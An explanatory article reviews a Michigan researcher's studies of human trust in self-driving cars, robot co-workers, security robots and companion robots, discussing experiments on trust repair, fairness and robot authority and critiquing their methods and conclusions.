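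Michigan researchers had earlier identified three personality traits in a car that made people feel safer with it, even people who lacked those traits themselves, according to Michigan Public's *Driverless cars can't just be safe, they also need to be nice* (2019). The two results are compatible, since someone may like a familiar voice and still want a car that drives more considerately than they do.

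The voice result resembles the small, short-lived bias towards one's own group in the 2009 study of swift trust. A preference for a matching voice might also fade after a few weeks of driving, but six videos are too few to show whether it does.

A familiar voice does not make a car safer, so if it raises trust in a car that brakes badly, the result is overtrust. The researchers were more concerned about stereotypes, and suggested customisable, gender-neutral or nonhuman voices. Robert said the findings reveal "how societal stereotypes shape AV design".

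### The Uber crash and robotaxis in 2026

Robert was already leading a study of pedestrians' trust when a self-driving Uber car killed Elaine Herzberg in March 2018. In *Self-driving fatality* (2018), a University of Michigan notice offering experts to the press, he said drivers can predict pedestrians partly because they have been pedestrians themselves. Engineers were still struggling to teach a car to interpret people in the same way. He told Clemson World that "we have to be careful to not oversell the technology". A car weighing a ton or two can't stop instantly, however good its software. He thought the Uber's lidar, which measures distance with light, should have detected Herzberg, and he attributed the crash to several factors.

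His point that driving is social, and that people routinely break its rules, explains only part of what went wrong. Meyer (2018) reported in *Uber Reportedly Knows Why* that Uber had come to believe the fault lay in the software that decides whether to avoid an object in the car's path. If a car doesn't treat a person as something to avoid, it fails before social understanding matters. The car also had a safety driver on board, who didn't intervene. Within two weeks of the crash, Robert had a $300,000 grant from Mcity to study how to predict whether drivers are ready to take over and how to alert them, according to the University of Michigan School of Information's *Robert to research drivers' takeover performance in self-driving cars* (2018).

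TechYes reported that by spring 2026 robotaxis were operating in about a dozen cities and companies such as Waymo had little trouble finding customers. The social difficulty of driving has not kept driverless cars off ordinary streets, but it still causes problems. When a power cut in San Francisco put traffic lights out in December 2025, many Waymo cars froze and blocked junctions. Human drivers usually manage at a dark junction by watching one another and taking turns, which is roughly the ability Robert had in mind.

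Other failures have had less to do with social skill. Waymo recalled about 3,800 vehicles in 2026 after at least one drove into standing floodwater, according to Hoodline's *Waymo Robotaxis Roll Into Detroit While Crash Rules Stall Out* (2026). Futurism reported that a Waymo car struck and injured a child near a Santa Monica school early that year, which led to a federal investigation. Robert's warning against overselling still seems right, but judging whether robotaxis are more or less dangerous than human drivers would require comparing their crash rates.

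Public trust has lagged behind the spread of the service. In a poll of 2,081 American consumers in March 2026, also reported by TechYes, 53 per cent said they wouldn't ride in a robotaxi. Some of them may trust a safe service too little, and others may have good reasons not to ride. Many live where no robotaxis operate, so they are judging the service much as Robert's students judged a stranger before seeing any behaviour.

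Two days after the 2018 crash, Robert discussed how cities should talk to residents about tests of automated vehicles, according to Michigan Public's *What does the first pedestrian fatality mean for self-driving cars* (2018). As Waymo prepared to start service in Detroit in April 2026, Axios' *Waymo's Detroit rollout raises oversight questions* (2026) reported that no single public body in Michigan, Robert's own state, was fully in charge of how such cars fit into city streets.

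## Trust in robots as co-workers and as authorities

Warehouse workers may compare a robot with the colleague it replaced, and shoppers may compare a robot at the door of a mall with a human guard. Robert has studied both situations, often with doctoral students from UMSI.

### Similarity to a robot co-worker

Robert's 2009 study of swift trust found that people trust a stranger slightly more when the two share a label, even a meaningless one. Sangseok You, who earned a doctorate at UMSI in 2017, studied with him whether similarity also makes people willing to work with a robot. *Facilitating Employee Intention to Work with Robots* (You and Robert, 2017) proposed an experiment on surface-level similarity, meaning physical likeness, and deep-level similarity, which covers work style, values, attitudes, beliefs and knowledge. You and Robert also wanted to know whether similarity matters more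 or less when the work is risky.

Researchers recruited 200 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for short online tasks, according to the University of Michigan School of Information's *Robots with personality seem more trustworthy* (2018). Each person was in one of eight conditions, which differed in how closely the robot resembled the participant. The researchers also examined how physical danger, as in military work or a space mission, affected people's willingness to accept a robot co-worker. Robert said that making the robots more human in appearance and apparent personality raised trust.

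That summary conflates a robot's resemblance to people in general with its resemblance to a particular person. Robert's example was a robot programmed to support the Philadelphia Eagles, who were about to play the New England Patriots in the Super Bowl. The robot might seem more human to everyone, but only Eagles supporters would find it similar to themselves. A company could also program the robot to support whichever team each worker likes. The similarity would then raise trust without being evidence that the robot does its job well.

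Robert attributed part of people's wariness of robots to job losses. An online experiment can hardly reproduce that source of wariness, since the participants had no job that the robot might take.

In *Trusting and Working with Robots*, You and Robert (2024) returned to the subject with relational demography theory, which management scholars use to explain how differences between co-workers affect trust. They treated being a robot as one such difference, alongside gender, and asked when people would prefer a robot to a human colleague.

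### Trust repair after repeated errors

Similarity affects how a working relationship begins. Connor Esterwood, then a doctoral student at UMSI and now an assistant professor at Wayne State University, worked with Robert on what happens after the robot makes a mistake. Esterwood and Robert (2022) define trust repair as an effort to restore trust after a real or perceived violation, and list four usual forms. Suppose a warehouse robot hands a worker the wrong box:

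- An apology expresses regret: "I'm sorry, that was the wrong box."
- A denial rejects the blame: "I gave you the box on the list."
- An explanation gives a cause: "The label was damaged and I misread it."
- A promise commits the robot to doing better: "I'll get the next one right."

Earlier experiments on these strategies had mixed results. Esterwood and Robert (2022), in *Having The Right Attitude*, counted three studies in which a robot's apology repaired trust and three in which it didn't. They suspected that the listener's attitude to robots made a difference. According to the abstract of their experiment in the research archive CPS-VO, 100 people each saw one of the four strategies over three violations of trust. Attitude affected how well the strategies worked, especially promises.

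In *Three Strikes and you are out!* (2023), Esterwood and Robert asked whether a robot can ever fully repair trust. They had 240 people work with a robot co-worker that sometimes made mistakes and then tried to win trust back with one of the four strategies. After repeated mistakes, no strategy had fully restored the robot's trustworthiness. Apologies, explanations and promises worked about equally well, and all three restored people's view of the robot's benevolence but not of its ability or integrity. Denials were consistently the least effective.

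The results for ability make sense, because an apology is no evidence that the robot can now read labels, and only getting the next boxes right would be. The recovery of benevolence is probably less impressive than it sounds. Handing over the wrong box is incompetent but not unkind, so people may have lost little faith in the robot's goodwill to begin with. Esterwood and Robert had pointed out in 2022 that researchers had not explicitly studied violations of benevolence by robots, such as a robot undermining one teammate to help another. An apology might restore much less trust after a violation like that.

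More surprisingly, promises fared no worse than apologies on integrity, even though each new mistake broke the last promise.

Robert said the results support the adage "three strikes and you're out", according to the University of Michigan School of Information's *Robot* (2023). The adage would fit only if people forgave the first two mistakes completely and then refused to forgive the third. The main finding, that no strategy fully repaired trustworthiness, doesn't show such a threshold. The researchers also extended the conclusion to trust between people, which an experiment with a robot can't support. People have ways of making amends that the robot lacked, such as staying late to fix the problem.

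Their practical advice is sounder. Esterwood said that a robot should master a task before it tries to win back trust, since further failures may make the loss permanent. Robert added that workers who distrust a robot may work around it, do their jobs less well as a result and even be fired. The US Army gave Robert and Tilbury $250,000 to $300,000 for a project on trust repair in teams of people and machines, which ran from 2021 to 2023, according to Robert's website.

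Low trust doesn't always stop people from relying on a robot. In a virtual-reality experiment led by the University of California, Merced, nearly three in five participants followed a robot into mortal danger after it had lost its way and admitted mistakes, according to the Turlock Journal's *Why people in an experiment followed flawed robots into mortal danger*. Unlike *Three Strikes*, which measured people's opinions of the robot, the Merced experiment recorded their behavior. Someone in a burning building may follow a guide they doubt because they have no better one. If employees keep using an unreliable robot, that doesn't show they trust it again.

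### Security robots in public places

A worker usually knows why a robot co-worker is there and who owns it, but a passer-by may not know either about a security robot. *Would I Feel More Secure With a Robot?* (Marcu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 17 people in the United States about security robots. Gabriela Marcu led the team of five researchers, which included Robert.

The team recruited through social media and advertised a study of "robots used in public places", leaving out the word "security" to avoid attracting only people with strong views. They interviewed participants remotely in the summer and autumn of 2020, asking first about robots in general and then about security robots. Next they showed photographs of an airport, a shopping mall, a grocery store, a playground and a residential street, with a Knightscope K5, a patrol robot about five feet tall, digitally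 added. They left direct questions about privacy and surveillance until the end to see whether people would raise those subjects themselves.

Interviewees saw three main benefits. A robot might deter crime by its presence, it might summon help or intervene, and women might have less to fear from it than from a male guard. One woman said she would be more scared of a human guard in a dark parking lot, because a machine has no bad intentions. Another, who speaks with a foreign accent, cared more about being attacked than about who held information on her. Earlier surveys gave mixed results on whether women accept security robots more readily than men, and these interviews suggest one reason some do.

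The same robot alarmed other participants. One said seeing it in a parking lot would make her wonder what crime had happened. Another feared it could be programmed to target Black people in a white suburb, and mentioned Ahmaud Arbery, a young Black man whom three white men chased and shot dead while he was jogging in Georgia in 2020. That participant accepted a robot at a playground by day but expected it to report homeless people sleeping there at night.

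Participants also didn't know how much the robot would act on its own. They worried about errors if the robot was in control and about the operator's agenda if a person was. In the terms Robert takes from Mayer and colleagues, they doubted the machine's ability and its operator's integrity and benevolence. They disagreed about which operator would be best. One participant would trust neither local police nor immigration agents, while another preferred government to private firms because firms answer to whoever pays them.

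Many participants would give up some privacy for protection in risky places. Facial recognition was the main exception, though one thought it reasonable at a crowded concert.

The study's 17 interviews can show what kinds of concern people have, but not how common each one is. None of the participants was Black or over 64, so the study missed people who may have the most to fear from a biased patrol robot. The interviews took place during nationwide protests against police violence, which the researchers recognised may have drawn more attention to race. None of the participants had knowingly encountered a security robot.

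### Power and rewards

Human guards have authority partly because people believe they have the right to give orders. A robot's authority is less certain. Marcu and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people cheated slightly more, and felt less guilty about it, in front of a robot authority than a human one. In another, half the participants followed a security robot's spoken instructions.

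Xin Ye, a doctoral student at UMSI with a first degree in psychology, has studied the sources of this authority with Robert. Ye and Robert (2025), in *Security Robot Power and Acceptance*, applied a classification that the social psychologists John French and Bertram Raven published in 1959. French and Raven listed five bases of power over other people:

| Basis of power | Why people comply | How a security robot might have it |
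|---|---|---|
| Coercive | They expect punishment if they refuse | It can report them to the police |
| Reward | They expect a benefit | It can give them a parking discount |
| Legitimate | They accept a right to give orders | It carries a city's badge |
| Expert | They believe it knows more than they do | It has detected a gas leak |
| Referent | They like or identify with it | It is a familiar local mascot |

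A patrol robot's power is mostly coercive, which helps explain why it makes people uneasy. *Rewarding Trust* (2025), also by Ye and Robert, examines whether a robot's ability to offer rewards affects the public's trust and acceptance. The idea is sensible, but rewards can produce obedience without trust. A driver who moves a car for a discount hasn't become willing to be vulnerable to the robot, and may ignore it once the discounts stop.

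### Fairness and shared values

Fairness might give a robot's authority a firmer basis. Ye and Robert examined fairness in *Trusting Security Robotic Authority* (2026) because it is central to how the public responds to human authorities. They distinguish interactional fairness, or how an authority treats the person it is dealing with, from distributive fairness, or whether it treats everyone equally.

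A robot that stops people cycling through a pedestrian area would be interactionally fair if it politely explained the rule and the reason for it. It would be distributively fair if it stopped every cyclist, not just teenagers. A robot can be fair in either way without being fair in the other, for example if it is polite but stops only teenagers.

Clear explanations and consistent enforcement, two kinds of fairness, each increased trust in robots with authority, according to the University of Michigan School of Information's *Robots are enforcing rules. How they treat people matters* (2026). In Robert's vehicle research, people likewise trusted a car more when it explained an action before taking it.

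In *The Dynamics of Human Fairness Judgments towards a Robot*, Claure, Narcomey and colleagues at Yale studied how people's judgements of a robot's fairness change over time. They had a robot support the players in a multiplayer version of the video game Space Invaders, in which each participant competed against a second robot. If people are slow to revise a judgement of unfairness, a security robot that treats one group badly for a week might remain unpopular long after its owner has corrected the fault.

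Outside an experiment, one of the two kinds of fairness is easier to see than the other. A cyclist knows at once whether the robot was polite, but it takes records of many encounters to tell whether it stops some groups more often than others. An operator could gain trust with little effort by improving the explanations, without correcting a biased pattern of stops, so public trust is poor evidence that a robot enforces rules equally.

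Ye and Robert have also presented work on how fairness and value alignment affect people's cooperation with security robots, according to Michigan Robotics' *An exoskeleton that cuts ankle torque 19%, an AI co-pilot for shipbuilders* (2026). Value alignment here means a person's sense that the robot shares their values. AI researchers usually use the phrase to mean that a system acts on the values people want it to have, which a robot could fail to do even if it gave a strong impression of sharing them.

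The idea resembles the deep-level similarity in the 2018 experiment, but it is harder to apply to a robot acting as a public authority. A co-worker robot can adapt its manner to one colleague, but a patrol robot has to deal with both the resident who wants rough sleepers removed and the rough sleepers themselves.

### Acceptance and deployment

These findings don't show that a given park or mall should have a security robot. People may accept a robot because it is polite or reject it because it looks sinister, regardless of whether it is useful. Research on how to raise acceptance can also help buyers who have already chosen a robot, even if they chose badly.

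In *Human Security Robot Interaction*, a page about his research, Robert calls security robots "vital for protecting people and property", which assumes much of the answer. But he also says he wants people's interactions with them to be "community-supported", and a community could presumably withhold that support. Ye's profile at the University of Michigan School of Information, *Xin Ye*, describes her aim as design and deployment "in the service of the public good".

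Marcu and colleagues give the best reply, arguing that the people who will live with a robot should have a say in its design and deployment. They also ask whether security is really the problem in each case. If people are sleeping in a park because they have nowhere to go, a robot that helped them find services might do more good than one that reported them.

Real deployments give some reason for doubt. Proof News counted at least 21 security robot systems in the United States over the past decade, according to Iowa Public Radio's *The rise and fall of AI-assisted robot guards and cops* (2026). Police in Dublin, Ohio, retired a Knightscope K5 from a public parking garage within a year, after it produced no arrests or citations, according to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… cop out*. The lack of arrests isn't conclusive, because a robot that deterred every thief would also produce none.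 A better test would compare crime in the garage before and after the robot arrived, and also compare it with crime in similar garages without robots.

In an interview with Imaginize.World, a site that publishes conversations about the future, Robert said that a robot with only a camera and a way to report crime could make a dangerous street safer, but that many residents would still feel watched and threatened. He suggested letting each city vote on what its robots may report. In his example, one city might have its robots identify undocumented immigrants while another, five miles away, forbids it, and people who object could avoid the first city.

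Local votes would be more democratic than leaving the choice to police departments and manufacturers. But the people a robot is most likely to single out are often a minority, and some of them, including undocumented immigrants, can't vote. A family with jobs and a school nearby can't easily move away, either. A vote would need limits that a majority can't remove.

### Physical and virtual robots

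Much research on robots involves no physical robot. Participants watch a video, use a simulation or wear a virtual-reality headset. These methods are cheaper and safer, and they let researchers recruit more people. Critics object that sharing a room with a machine is a different experience, a view known as the embodiment hypothesis. Esterwood, Ye, Ruijia Guan and Robert addressed the dispute in the journal *Science Robotics* in 2026. *Do robots need bodies?* (Hindi, 2026) describes their argument.

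Some studies have found that people consider physical robots more useful, more engaging or easier to use than virtual ones, while others have found little difference. The four researchers want to know when, where and for whom virtual robots are valid, and conclude that it is a mistake to ask whether they are valid in general. A physical robot may be essential for studying handovers, movement through a shared space or physical danger, while a virtual one may be enough for studying speech, persuasion or general social impressions. Robert said that this division is still a guess and that researchers should begin testing it.

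The argument is convenient for researchers who rely on virtual robots, as Robert often has, but it is reasonable. It also helps sort the robot studies described here. *Three Strikes* is fairly well suited to a virtual robot, since apologies and promises are speech. Its mistakes are less suited to one, because a robot that drops a heavy box near someone's foot may be harder to forgive than one that gets an answer wrong on a screen. The 2018 experiment was online, so it could test first impressions of a robot co-worker, but its findings about physical danger are weaker because the participants weren't exposed to any.

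Marcu's participants could discuss who should control a security robot from photographs, and one even found the K5's size intimidating in a picture of an indoor space. But photographs are poor evidence of how people would behave if the robot rolled towards them. In research on fairness, a screen can probably convey whether an explanation is clear, but perhaps not how it feels when a large machine blocks the way. The Merced result needs similar caution, since people who know a fire is virtual can safely follow a bad guide. The same applies to the driving-simulator studies, in which no one could be hurt.

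To settle the matter, researchers would have to run the same experiment with both physical and virtual robots, and with enough people to detect a modest difference. A team that included George Mason University researchers has already used a physical robot, recording changes in people's brains, hormones and behaviour as the robot began to violate their expectations.

### Companion robots and emotional dependence

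Robert told Imaginize.World that a relationship with a companion robot could be more visceral than one with a chatbot because the robot is physically present. He said that within 10 or 15 years, a grandfather might have a robot that serves as his girlfriend, housekeeper and nurse, and a traveler might expect an airline to treat a companion robot like any other passenger.

He worries most about people who are already isolated. Young adults who have had bad experiences with their peers may prefer a machine that never disagrees with them, which he called the next step of the echo chamber. He said older people are the main market for assistive robots and are also likely to be lonely. He also saw a benefit in robots that could teach autistic children how to behave with others, since another child might just walk away. He left open whether a widower of 70 is better off with a chatbot modelled on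 his late wife or with nobody.

Robert said that designers want people to rely on technology "in a deep and meaningful way", and that they will achieve this through emotional bonds, "for better or for worse". He had already published an article titled *The Growing Problem of Humanizing Robots* in 2017. In his experiments he mostly looks for ways to increase trust, but a companion robot can do harm if people trust it too much.

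Robert compared losing a robot that its manufacturer has stopped supporting to the death of a pet or a loved one. An owner in that position has misplaced their trust, because although the robot may seem benevolent, the owner is vulnerable to a company whose decisions they can neither see nor control.

### Fair AI for managing employees

Robert also told the interviewer that some tasks, such as telling a patient that they have cancer, should stay with people. He has not said the same about managing staff, a subject he had covered in *Designing Fair AI for Managing Employees in Organizations* (2020), written with Casey Pierce, Liz Marquis and others. That paper starts from the fact that companies already use AI to manage workers, sometimes unfairly, and that workers who feel unfairly treated tend to put in less effort or leave. It reviews earlier research and proposes a design agenda, but it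 doesn't test any system.

The paper takes its ideas of fairness from research on organisations. Besides distributive and interactional fairness, it includes procedural fairness, which concerns how an authority reaches its decisions. Consistent enforcement of a rule is arguably as much a matter of procedural fairness as of distributive fairness. The paper also considers remedying unfairness, either by punishing whoever was responsible or by repairing the harm.

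Suppose scheduling software cuts a delivery driver's shifts because of late deliveries caused by a closed bridge. Interactional fairness would require a respectful explanation, and procedural fairness would require a way to challenge the decision. If the challenge succeeded, repairing the harm would mean restoring the shifts and paying the lost wages, not just having the software apologize.
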